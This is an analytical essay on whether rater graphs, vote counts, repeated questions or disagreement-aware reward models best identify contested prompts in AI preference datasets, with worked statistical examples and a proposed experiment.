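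Some earlier evidence for personal reward models came from a software error. The released code for LoRe, a method that also gives each rater personal weights, stored the preferred response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to 59%. Andreou and Sirivianos did find that people's Community Notes ratings on some topics predicted their ratings on others, but those notes concern public disputes, while much of the preference data consists of everyday requests.

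### One peak or two?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked about values more directly in a survey they ran before collecting Community Alignment. The 15,000 participants, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected and edited three of the responses, two to represent opposite ends of a value dimension and one to represent a balanced position. The fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model.

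Most prompts concerned two dimensions from earlier research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from emphasizing physical and economic security to emphasizing self-expression. For example, one response to someone struggling with a loss might offer the comfort of faith, and another might say that healing takes time. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each dimension, leaving out prompts where the person chose the ordinary response.

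In every country the averages varied widely but formed a single peak near the balanced position. Two sharply opposed camps would have produced two peaks. Most people in this survey seem to have moderate or mixed preferences.

Camps could still produce a single peak, because each person's average comes from only a few choices. The two dimensions cover 70% of the prompts, so each person saw about seven prompts on each. Suppose five of those remain after leaving out the ordinary responses, and that there are two equal camps. Members choose their own camp's value half the time, the balanced response 30% of the time and the opposite value 20% of the time. The camps' average scores are then 0.65 and 0.35, but chance spreads individual scores with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Two equal bell curves form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which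 here is about 0.35. The camps' averages are only 0.30 apart, so the camps would merge into a single peak.

The wide variation is equally hard to interpret. If everyone picked among the three edited responses at random, their averages over five choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.18, and people would appear in every part of the chart. One could separate lasting values from chance by calculating each person's score on half of the prompts and checking how well it predicts their score on the other half.

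To compare people's choices with what language models write, the researchers also gave the survey's prompts to 21 models and had another model classify the responses. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression sides, in a region that contained only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four responses to the same prompt, none was traditional, or none emphasised security, in 60% to 80% of cases.

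Real camps could stay hidden if the candidate responses don't differ on the values that divide raters. For example, if every response gives secular comfort, religious and secular raters have no reason to split along religious lines, and they may choose by length or tone instead. A rater graph would then show no camps, or camps based on style, even if the raters held strongly opposed values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how much the candidate responses matter by training models on the PRISM prompts with different sets of responses. A judge model picked the response in each pair that better fitted a chosen value, such as traditional beliefs. When the responses came from ordinary sampling, the trained models barely moved towards that value, even when 21 different models had written the responses. The researchers then had a single model write four responses with diverse values. Models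 trained on those beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. So ordinary preference data had captured little of the judge's preferences, even though they were perfectly consistent.

The lack of stable camps in PRISM might therefore come from its responses rather than its raters. This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, where personal terms still didn't help even though the responses in at least the first turn of every conversation were written to represent diverse values.

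### Do men, women or party supporters form camps?

Another approach starts with groups whose members are already known and tests whether they behave like camps. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) did this for judgments of offensive or toxic comments, using 2,338 YouTube comments from the channels of US news networks and a sample of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

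The group association index is the level of agreement among a group's members divided by their level of agreement with everyone outside the group, with both corrected for chance. In a camp, people agree more with each other than with outsiders, so the index should be above 1.

| Group | YouTube: inside | YouTube: outside | YouTube: index | Other sites: inside | Other sites: outside | Other sites: index |
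|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.10 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Men | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Women | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.13 |

Republicans agreed less with each other than with other raters in both datasets. Democrats have an index above 1, but so do independents, who don't share a party. The order of the indexes for men and women reversed from one dataset to the other. All the agreement scores are low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so knowing someone's party or gender would do little to help predict their judgment of a particular comment.

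Dividing people more finely produced larger differences. Republican women had an index of 1.43 on the YouTube comments and 1.20 on the others, while Republican men were well below 1 on both. A camp may therefore lie within a demographic group, and comparing whole groups would miss it. But with this many groups and measures, some large values are likely to arise by chance. Researchers can search a rater graph for groups without knowing which demographic labels to try.

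Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked how much demographic groups contribute to polarized ratings. They used normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU), a measure of how far a set of ratings is from having a single peak. Let f_i be the share of raters who gave rating i, and let m be the most common rating. For each other rating i, let j be the neighbouring rating one step closer to m. Then

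nDFU = (largest value of f_i − f_j) / f_m

Suppose ten people use a five-point scale, and 4, 1, 0, 2 and 3 of them choose points 1 to 5. The peak is the 4 people at point 1. The largest rise away from the peak is from 0 people at point 3 to 2 people at point 4, so nDFU is 2/4, or 0.5. If the counts never rise away from the peak, nDFU is 0. If half the people choose 1 and half choose 5, it is 1.

nDFU doesn't work on a plain choice between A and B. With only two options, the shares can't fall and then rise again, so the score is 0 even for a 50-50 vote. Adding an empty middle option makes the score equal to the smaller share divided by the larger one, which contains no more information than the vote split. nDFU is useful when raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, because it can then distinguish raters with strong opposing preferences from a cluster of raters near the middle.

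To assess a group, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare the average nDFU inside it, O, with the average inside random groups of the same size, R:

apunim = (O − R) / (1 − R)

Race had statistically significant effects in three of four datasets, and gender did in two. The effects were small in the two DICES datasets, which have by far the most raters per item. In DICES-990, they were 0.028 for men and −0.025 for women. The largest effect was 0.53, for transgender raters in a dataset of toxic comments, but it is based on only 31 cases.

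According to the published explanation, a negative value means that a group's members are divided, but the formula gives a positive value in that case. Whichever is right, the effects aren't consistent across datasets. Black raters have a value of −0.043 in DICES-350 and 0.091 in DICES-990, although both datasets cover the safety of chatbot responses.

The significance test is also flawed because it compares the observed value with the average of many random groupings. Drawing more groupings makes the estimate of that average more precise, so with enough of them even a tiny difference becomes significant. Counting how many random groupings produce a value as extreme as the observed one would avoid this, but the researchers found that kind of test too slow.

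The estimate that 20 raters per item are enough comes from drawing samples of different sizes and checking how much the measured polarization within groups varied. Adding raters beyond 20 made it only slightly more stable. Only the DICES datasets have that many raters, and most of their conversations produced little polarization, so prompts that divide people more might need more raters. MultiPref has four votes per comparison, far fewer than even 20.

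### Polarization that no group explains

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report that some polarization can't be explained by any possible grouping of raters, whether by gender, by values or by whether they have had lunch. If so, no rater graph could trace it to camps. They call this inherent polarization and define it for a comment as

inherent polarization = lowest nDFU in any group of at least three of its raters

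They tried every such group when a comment had fewer than ten raters, and 1,000 random divisions when it had more. Inherent polarization was 0 for every conversation in DICES. In two datasets with about five or six raters per comment, it was often above 0 and sometimes reached 1. They suggest that small samples may leave out the hidden group that would explain the division.

A simpler explanation is the number of raters. Three people who give the same rating have an nDFU of 0, which is enough to make a comment's inherent polarization 0. On a five-point scale, any 11 raters must include three who agree, because ten is the most that can fit with two per point. The smaller of the two DICES panels has about 70 raters, so a comment's inherent polarization must be 0 on any scale with up to 34 points. It would be 0 even if half the raters chose one extreme, half chose the other, and none of their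 characteristics were related to their choice.

The 1,000 random divisions don't cover every possible group, so in principle they could have missed the raters who agree. The researchers also drew samples of 5 to 50 DICES raters and again found 0. A result of 0 isn't guaranteed for samples of five, and it fits their observation that most DICES conversations caused little disagreement. But it isn't evidence that hidden groups explain the disagreement that did occur.

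Values above 0 are no more informative when there are few raters. Suppose four people rate a comment 1, 1, 5 and 5. Two camps of two would fully explain these ratings, but the definition requires at least three people in a group. Every group of three contains two raters from one side and one from the other, and its nDFU is 0.5. The measure therefore treats a 2-2 split as polarization that no grouping can explain. With five raters, a 3-2 split between the same extremes gives 0, because the three who agree now count as a group.

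Camps explain disagreement only if polarization is low within every camp, not just in the least polarized group one can find. The same people must also form the camps on other items, which can't be shown by analyzing each item separately. Inherent polarization is therefore no reason to give up on rater graphs, nor is its absence from DICES a reason to expect them to work.

### How many groups do algorithms find?

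Researchers have looked for hidden groups of raters in many kinds of rating data, and they usually report more than one. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clustered people who had labelled texts as sexist or not. It chose the number of groups by silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next nearest one. For the 348 English-language raters, the score was highest with three groups, which labelled an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist.

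These groups differ mainly in how readily people say yes, so they look more like slices of a continuous range than like camps. Among the Spanish-language raters, the silhouette score was highest for two groups, though the researchers used three. One of those two groups contained people who said yes to anywhere from 7% to 89% of texts. The score can't be calculated for a single group, because it needs a second group for comparison. Differences in leniency should matter less when raters compare two responses.

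Some methods estimate the number of groups from the data, so they can return a single group. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) describes such a model. It found two groups in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and gave an average probability of about 0.7 to preferences held back for testing. That is well above chance, but it doesn't show that two groups predict better than one, because a model with one group could also predict that people will prefer a popular film to a bad one.

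*Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) reports four groups among 5,000 people who ranked ten types of sushi. The researchers added groups until the improvement in fit levelled off, and deciding where that happens is partly a matter of judgment. They used only the total number of people who ranked each type above each other type. The four groups account for these totals, but the totals can't establish whether the same people hold all the preferences of one group.

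Polis, an online consultation tool, is the best-known setting in which opinion groups appear. Participants see short statements about a public question, one at a time, and agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. The Taiwanese platform vTaiwan used Polis to consult on how to regulate Uber, and Anthropic used it to gather views from about 1,000 Americans for a document meant to guide language models.

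In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected data from 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. Polis uses principal component analysis to place each participant on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, then groups participants who are close together. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 75% had two, 18% had three, and the rest had four or five.

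Polis data suit this purpose better than most preference data. The median participant casts about 32 votes. In a conversation of median size, two such participants would have about eight statements in common if the software assigned statements at random, compared with 3.4 shared comparisons in MultiPref. All the statements in a conversation also concern the same question, so disagreements about unrelated topics don't make camps harder to detect. If people form camps on public questions, Polis should be able to find them.

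But the software always selects between two and five groups, so, as with METIS, finding two groups is no evidence of a real division. Participants in Polis may also agree on a lot, since 82% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

The number of groups also depends on how Polis calculates them. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Neither number is necessarily right, but if the public were split into two firm, well-separated camps, both methods should find two groups.

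For much of its history, Polis has also been designed to show people divisive statements more often. The statements that best separate people lie far from the centre of the map, and a statement's priority rises with its distance from the centre. The software therefore collects more votes on statements where groups differ, so the map may show a sharper division than it would if statements were chosen at random. Raters of AI responses, by contrast, usually judge whatever prompts they are given.

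The groups in Polis may still be real. Polis exports list each participant's votes, so a researcher could test the groups by shuffling the votes, as with a rater graph. The 85 conversations with two reported groups would be a good place to start, because they include public disputes, where camps are more likely than among people judging recipes and wedding toasts.

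## When does a graph score beat counting the votes?

The simplest way to look for contested prompts is to flag those with the most evenly split votes. This requires no rater identities and no overlap between raters. A graph is worth the extra work only if it finds contested prompts that the vote count misses, or rules out prompts that the count wrongly flags.

### Four prompts and a hundred raters

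Suppose 100 raters form two camps of 50, and the analyst knows which camp each rater belongs to. Every rater judges the same four prompts. The first asks whether doctors should help dying patients end their lives, the second asks for a wedding toast, and the third is an arithmetic question. The fourth asks how to pick a lock. Its first response explains how, and its second refuses.

The usual measure of how evenly a vote splits is entropy. If a share p of the raters chooses the first response,

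entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits for a unanimous vote and 1 bit for a 50-50 vote. A simple camp measure, closely related to camp alignment, is the correlation between a rater's camp and vote. If the camps are equal in size and shares p₁ and p₂ of their members choose the first response,

correlation = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

| Prompt | Camp 1 votes for first response | Camp 2 votes for first response | Entropy (bits) | Correlation |
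|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wedding toast | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Lock-picking | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.72 | 0.5 |

Assisted dying and the wedding toast have the same entropy but different correlations. The correlation also ranks lock-picking above the toast, because all 20 raters who preferred the refusal belong to one camp. If 40 raters in each camp had preferred the explanation, the entropy would still be 0.72 bits, but the correlation would be 0.

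However, the toast's correlation of 0 could mean either that its raters chose at random or that they have firm tastes unrelated to their camps. If they have firm tastes, the prompt is contested, and the camp measure misses it.

### Four votes instead of a hundred

If only four raters from a large, evenly divided pool judge a prompt, they all agree 12.5% of the time, and when they do, the entropy of their votes is 0.

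Wrong flags are a bigger problem. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 50 split the rater pool evenly and the other 950 have a 90% majority. If a developer flags every prompt on which four raters disagree at all, they catch about 44 of the 50 but also wrongly flag about 327 of the 950. If they flag only 2-2 votes, they catch about 19 and wrongly flag about 46.

With four votes, all the raters come from the same camp one time in eight, so the camps can't be compared. The analyst must also infer which camp each rater belongs to, and every mistake weakens the measure. If a fifth of the raters in each camp are assigned to the wrong camp, the correlation for assisted dying falls from 0.8 to 0.48.

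### Cases in which the camps mislead

In the wedding toast example, the raters disagree firmly, but not along camp lines. Suppose the camps formed over how cautious a model should be, and each rater would repeat their choice of toast next month. Persistent disagreement, the τ that Saravanan and colleagues define, is then at its maximum of 1, yet the correlation with the camps is 0. Adding a second factor helps only if other prompts divide the raters in the same way as the toast does. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X still uses a single factor in Community Notes "to avoid overfitting", although it expects to add more as its data grow.

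When raters form three camps, a graph score can miss a division that follows camp lines exactly. Suppose there are 90 raters in camps of 30, which want brief, warm and detailed answers. On each of three prompts, two camps outvote the third, which is a different camp each time. Every vote is 60-30, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. A program that cuts the raters into equal halves has to split a camp. If it splits the detail camp evenly and keeps the other two whole, 15 dissenters fall in each half when that camp is outvoted, so the correlation between vote and half is 0. On the other two prompts it is 0.71.

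A graph could help most with a small minority, whose objections look like occasional mistakes in the vote count. If five raters out of 100 oppose everyone else, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, lower than for the arithmetic question. The correlation between group and vote is 1 if the analyst knows who the five are, but only 0.23 if a program splits the raters into two groups of 50 and puts all five in the same one. A minority this small is also hard to find. With four votes per prompt, about 81% of prompts have no vote from it. In a pool the size of MultiPref's, a 5% minority is about nine people, and all the pairs among them would share only about 120 judgments in total.

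Careless raters can form a camp if they share a shortcut. Suppose 50 raters are careful and 50 are in a hurry and pick the longer response. On an arithmetic question where the wrong answer is longer, all the careful raters choose the right answer and only 5 of the hurried ones do. The correlation between camp and vote is 0.90, higher than for assisted dying. Shuffling the votes wouldn't expose the problem, because the hurried raters do vote alike. An analyst could compare how long the two camps take and how accurately they answer questions with known answers. Attention checks alone may not be enough, since Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistent ratings persist among people who pass them.

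Differences in translation quality can produce the same pattern. If a response reads well in French but clumsily in Italian, 45 of 50 French raters and 5 of 50 Italian raters might choose it, the same numbers as in the assisted dying example. Treating each translation as a separate comparison avoids this error. Two teams working from different instructions could also look like opposing camps, but comparing raters only within a team avoids that.

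How a developer recruits raters could also create camps. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, the two pairs chose opposite winners, so the vote split 2-2, with crowdworkers on one side and experts on the other.

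Chance could explain this apparent division into camps. Suppose that experts and crowdworkers had identical preferences and that every rater picked the generally favoured response 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners on 11% of the comparisons where both members of each pair agreed. The two experts also disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons, which one would hardly expect of a camp. Randomly swapping the "expert" and "crowdworker" labels within each comparison would test whether the 9.2% is more than chance would produce.

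Neither entropy nor a graph helps with a new prompt until people vote on it, and they may never do so. *Needs More Ratings* examined 152,749 older Community Notes whose ratings were good enough for publication but too few. After the first day, 44.3% of these notes received no further ratings from eligible raters. A developer can assign raters to a prompt, which X can't do with its volunteers, but first has to decide which prompts should get the extra votes.

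### Getting more from the votes

Counting can be improved without a graph. One way is to let raters say that they have no preference. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index that makes use of such answers. If P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the low end, middle and high end of a scale,

opposition index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

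The index is 1 if half the raters choose each end of the scale, and 0.25 if a quarter choose each end and half choose the middle. With a forced choice, both cases would probably split close to 50-50. The index therefore filters out much of the indifference that would look like division if measured by entropy. It doesn't filter out random clicking at the two ends, and if raters can only pick one response or the other, it depends only on the vote split.

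Adding up votes can also give too much weight to their number. Reddit's formula for controversial posts, which Wang, Zhu and Yang, in *ControversialQA*, used to build a dataset of about 10,000 questions, is

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count / larger count)

A 50-50 vote scores 100, an 80-20 vote scores 3.2, and a 2-2 vote scores 4, so an even split among four people ranks above an 80-20 split among a hundred. This ranking problem does little harm on Reddit, where the researchers kept only busy discussions, but preference data consist almost entirely of small votes.

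Another option is to ask people which side they are on. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures approval of AI responses separately among people on the more liberal and the more conservative side of each issue. It measures how controversial an issue is by how much lower approval is when people get a balanced response instead of one that agrees with them.

Asking raters to declare a side has an advantage over a graph because the sides are specific to the issue. Someone can be on the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on guns without weakening either measurement. For well-known disputes, one extra question per rater may make a graph unnecessary. But the analyst has to know about a dispute in advance to ask about it.

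Jha's results suggest that choosing comparisons between closely matched models doesn't help find disagreement. Experts and crowdworkers had different majority labels on 48.1% of comparisons when the models were closest in quality, and on 51.4% when the models were furthest apart.

### Asking a language model

A language model can rate a prompt's controversy before anyone votes on it. In an early large test, *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to score 483,007 Quora questions from 1 to 5. It then selected 29,201 for human review, including about a third of those that scored 4 or 5 but only about one in 83 of the rest.

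Up to five people rated each question on how likely it was to provoke strong emotion and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions about it. A question counted as controversial if it averaged at least 4 on both ratings. GPT-3.5 had given 24,429 questions a 4 or 5, but only 2,281 questions passed the human review, so at most 9.3% of its high scores were right by this strict standard.

The number of controversial questions GPT-3.5 missed is harder to estimate. Each one that reviewers found among the low-scoring questions would represent about 83 in the full collection, so even a few would mean GPT-3.5 had missed hundreds. The reviewers' judgments also weren't very reliable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

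GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models would probably do better, but they would still be answering a different question. Sun and colleagues asked about the general public in the "Western world", which may not resemble a developer's raters. They also required strong emotion, which excludes stable differences in taste. Their example of a question with diverse opinions but little emotion is which dog breed is the most cheerful.

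Later projects also use such ratings to select material, but define them differently. *VAL-Bench* (2025) used the model Gemma 3 to filter controversy sections from Wikipedia and then extract 114,745 pairs of opposing prompts. *Argument Collapse* (2026) used a model to label debate questions as low, medium or high in sensitivity from the perspective of AI safety researchers. Exempting religious employers from contraception rules counts as high, and cleaning up rubbish in the New York subway counts as low.

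This kind of rating describes the topic, not the responses. A prompt about assisted dying will get a high rating even if both candidate responses take the same side. The ratings may be most useful for deciding where to collect more votes, since flagging the wrong prompt then wastes only those votes.

### Predicting disagreement from the text

Other researchers train or prompt models to predict the votes. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models on the text of comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hate or toxicity. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. The models separated comments with no opposition from those with a moderate amount, but they underestimated the most contested comments by the most, predicting only about 0.4 when the opposition index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest this is partly because such comments are rare in the training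 data and partly because the text contains no information about the raters' ideology or experience.

Disagreement seems harder to predict in preference data. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models of five sizes to estimate the share of raters who would choose each label. On HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23. Two smaller models they trained directly on human votes scored 0.00 and 0.02, although the better of the two reached 0.55 on hate speech.

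Part of the shortfall comes from having only four votes per prompt. Suppose half of all prompts divide raters evenly and half have a 90% majority. Even perfect predictions of each prompt's true split would have a correlation of only 0.57 with the variance of four votes. A result of 0.23 is therefore better than it looks, but still too weak to identify individual contested prompts.

Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models when raters were highly divided. In 85% of the cases the researchers read, the reasoning models focused on the instructions to raters and reasoned as if every rater would apply them the same way. Asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step improved its predictions, so the training, rather than the reasoning, may have caused the problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025,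 and newer ones would have to be tested separately.

Wang and colleagues got better results using labels based on many more votes. Their best classifier recognized controversial Reddit answers with an F1 score of 75 out of 100, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and wrong flags. These answers were easy to tell apart from the others, which were the ones readers liked best. On two forums, one aimed at men and one at women, the score fell to 70 and 67. A predictor trained on one pool of raters may therefore work less well on another.

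Disagreement among models, or between several answers from the same model, might also flag contested prompts, but a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. When Jha swapped the order of two responses, three models reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the output format changed, one model gave the same answer 47% of the time. All three models also agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, so a flag based on them could miss what divides the experts.

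Simple features of the text don't help much either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six of them, including length and rare vocabulary. Only length was significantly associated with disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more about longer texts.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

No one yet appears to have tested a graph score directly on preference data. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it uses images instead of text. Two groups of five professional designers compared the work of four image generators on nine criteria. For each criterion, the researchers checked whether the designers agreed more than random raters would, how large the majorities were, and whether majority preferences formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

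Every criterion differed from random rating on at least two of these measures, so the designers share some preferences. In principle, the measures can also reveal camps, because camps can push agreement below chance. If three designers always rank the images in one order and two in the reverse order, every majority is 60%, while five designers choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%. But the measures treat each prompt separately, so they don't show whether the same three designers keep siding together. In the larger study, on aesthetics, two designers share 2,400 comparisons, far more than two raters share in MultiPref, but five people are too few for a useful graph.

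A decisive experiment would need many raters, and it would have to compare methods at the same cost. It could work like this:

1. Choose 1,000 comparisons to search for contested prompts, some on public disputes and some on everyday requests. Give each method a budget of 12,000 judgments.
2. For the vote count, collect 12 votes on each comparison and rank them by entropy.
3. For the graph, have 200 raters judge the same 20 additional comparisons, which takes 4,000 judgments, and find camps from those. Spend the other 8,000 on the search, with four votes from each camp on every comparison.
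4. As a third method, ask six raters about each comparison twice.
5. Find out which prompts are really contested by asking a new group of raters, who took no part in the earlier steps, to judge a sample of the comparisons twice.
6. Deal out the votes again at random within each comparison and repeat the graph method. Any advantage it has should disappear.

The table shows what one might expect from steps 2 to 4, based on calculations for a large pool with two equal camps, not experimental results. The vote count flags a prompt if each response gets at least four of the 12 votes. The graph flags it if the number of raters who chose the first response differs by at least three between the camps. The repeated-question test flags it if each response gets at least two of the six first answers and at most one rater changes their answer.

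| Method | Firm camps, 90% against 10% | Firm split unrelated to camps | Coin tosses | Easy question, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 12 votes | 85% | 85% | 85% | 3% |
| Graph, all raters in the right camp | 81% | 7% | 7% | under 1% |
| Graph, a fifth in the wrong camp | 34% | 7% | 7% | under 1% |
| Ask six raters twice | 78% | 78% | 9% | 1% |

Suppose the 1,000 comparisons include 50 that divide the camps, 50 firm splits unrelated to the camps, 200 coin tosses and 700 easy questions. The vote count finds 85 of the 100 contested prompts, but only 31% of its flags are correct. With perfect camps, the graph finds 44, and 72% of its flags are correct. The repeated questions find 78, and 75% of their flags are correct. Under these assumptions, the graph finds more contested prompts than the repeated questions only if at least about 96% of the contested prompts divide the camps.

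The comparison between the graph and repeated questions depends heavily on how often raters remember their first answers. When raters have no preference but remember and repeat their first answer half the time, repeated questions flag 42% of those prompts as contested instead of 9%. The second round of questions should therefore come weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order. The graph doesn't have this weakness, and it is much cheaper when a developer already has votes with rater identities and enough overlap between raters, because it needs no new votes. In that situation, a graph could beat the vote count even though it loses to repeated questions at equal cost.

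Step 5 would require the most judgments. The general guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove would require, in the worst case, about 8,000 repeated pairs per comparison to classify 200 comparisons correctly with 95% probability, even if none was within 0.2 of the threshold. With 64 raters answering twice, the standard error of τ is roughly 0.13, which is enough to tell a firm split from coin tosses but not to rank similar prompts. For 200 comparisons, this takes 25,600 judgments, more than twice the number allotted to any method being tested. The sample should include many flagged prompts, but also enough unflagged ones to estimate how many contested prompts each method missed.

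That sample should also include some everyday prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange very different scores, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. Those 25 included all the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings. A test that used only political prompts would make raters look more stable than they are across a whole dataset.

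The best number of votes per prompt is also uncertain. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, simulated how to divide a fixed budget when comparing two AI models. More than ten raters per item often worked best when the metric used the full spread of answers. When it used only the most common answer, one or two raters were best in four of five datasets. The simulation treats a rater's answers to different items as independent, so it omits the pattern a graph is supposed to detect. The experiment should therefore try several panel sizes.

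The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as success. Jha did this by writing down when to stop and ruling out adding more models in search of a different result. A reasonable rule for the graph would be that its 100 highest-ranked prompts must include at least 15 more contested ones than the 100 with the highest entropy, for both everyday requests and public disputes.

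## What should be done with a prompt once it is flagged?

Flagging a prompt is useful only if the developer then treats it differently. Otherwise, a standard reward model learns from a comparison that annotators disagree on much as it learns from one they agree on, and the language model learns to give everyone the higher-scoring response.

### How standard reward models handle divided comparisons

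Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. Some used the Bradley-Terry formula, and others predicted the 1-to-5 score that raters gave each response. The researchers trained each kind twice, once on a single combined label per comparison and once on every rater's label.

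On HelpSteer2, the score-predicting model trained on combined labels scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when no rater had rejected the majority's choice. The average gap was 1.34 points on strong clashes, where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it, and 0.86 points when most raters had called a tie. The gap on strong clashes was therefore closer to the gap on agreement than to the gap on ties.

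Training on every rater's label made the models less confident overall, but Zhang and colleagues report that the models still favoured one response about as strongly on divided comparisons as on agreed ones. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's probability for its favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed comparisons and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

A finding by Verhoeven and colleagues may explain why. They found that reward models rely too heavily on simple features, such as length and compliance with the request, when scoring unfamiliar responses. Length is also the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref. A model that has learned longer responses usually win will confidently favour a long response even when half the raters wanted a short one.

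### Predicting a spread of rewards

Zhang and colleagues' alternative outputs two numbers for each response, an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much raters differ about it. The difference between the rewards of A and B then follows a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ allows for raters judging similar responses alike. During training, ρ equals a constant times the share of raters who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities for these labels match the shares of raters who chose them.

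Suppose A and B have the same average reward and ρ is 0. If σ is 0.3 for both, the model predicts that 76% of raters will call a tie. If σ is 3 for both, it predicts that only 9% will call a tie, while 36% will significantly prefer A and another 36% will significantly prefer B. A standard reward model would give a gap of 0 in both cases.

To find divided comparisons, the researchers calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

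and flag those with the lowest values. They choose λ using a separate set of comparisons. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and flags responses likely to receive a 1 or a 5.

The table shows how often each model predicted a rater's choice and how well it separated comparisons on which raters strongly disagreed from those on which they agreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the earlier mean-variance model.

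| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Single predicted score, all labels | – | – | 68% | 0.48 |
| Earlier mean-variance model | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| New mean-variance model | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
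| Probability of each score | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The best model on each dataset had an AUC about 0.16 higher than standard models, with little or no loss of accuracy. These models don't need rater identities, and once trained they can flag a prompt that nobody has voted on.

But an AUC of 0.62 is still low. Suppose 110 of 1,000 comparisons are strong clashes, about the rate in MultiPref, and the model's scores for clashes and for other comparisons form bell curves of equal width. If the developer accepts wrongly flagging 10% of the other comparisons, the model catches about 21 clashes and wrongly flags 89 others.

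Divided prompts also distort tests of finished models. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref annotators disagreed (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%). They also used their HelpSteer2 model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favoured compliance. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. Removing them from training is harder to justify, because users will still ask these questions.

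### What each option requires

The main options differ in whether the developer has to know which camp each rater belongs to.

| Option | Data required | Must camps be known? | What a graph could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the prompt | Vote split | No | Evidence that the split isn't just noise |
| Collect more ratings | Vote split | No | A way to sample from both camps |
| Ask a different question | Vote split | No | Little |
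| Train a reward model for each camp | Votes with each rater's camp | Yes | The camps themselves |
| Train a set of reward models to match the vote split | Vote splits | No | Evidence of which splits reflect lasting views |
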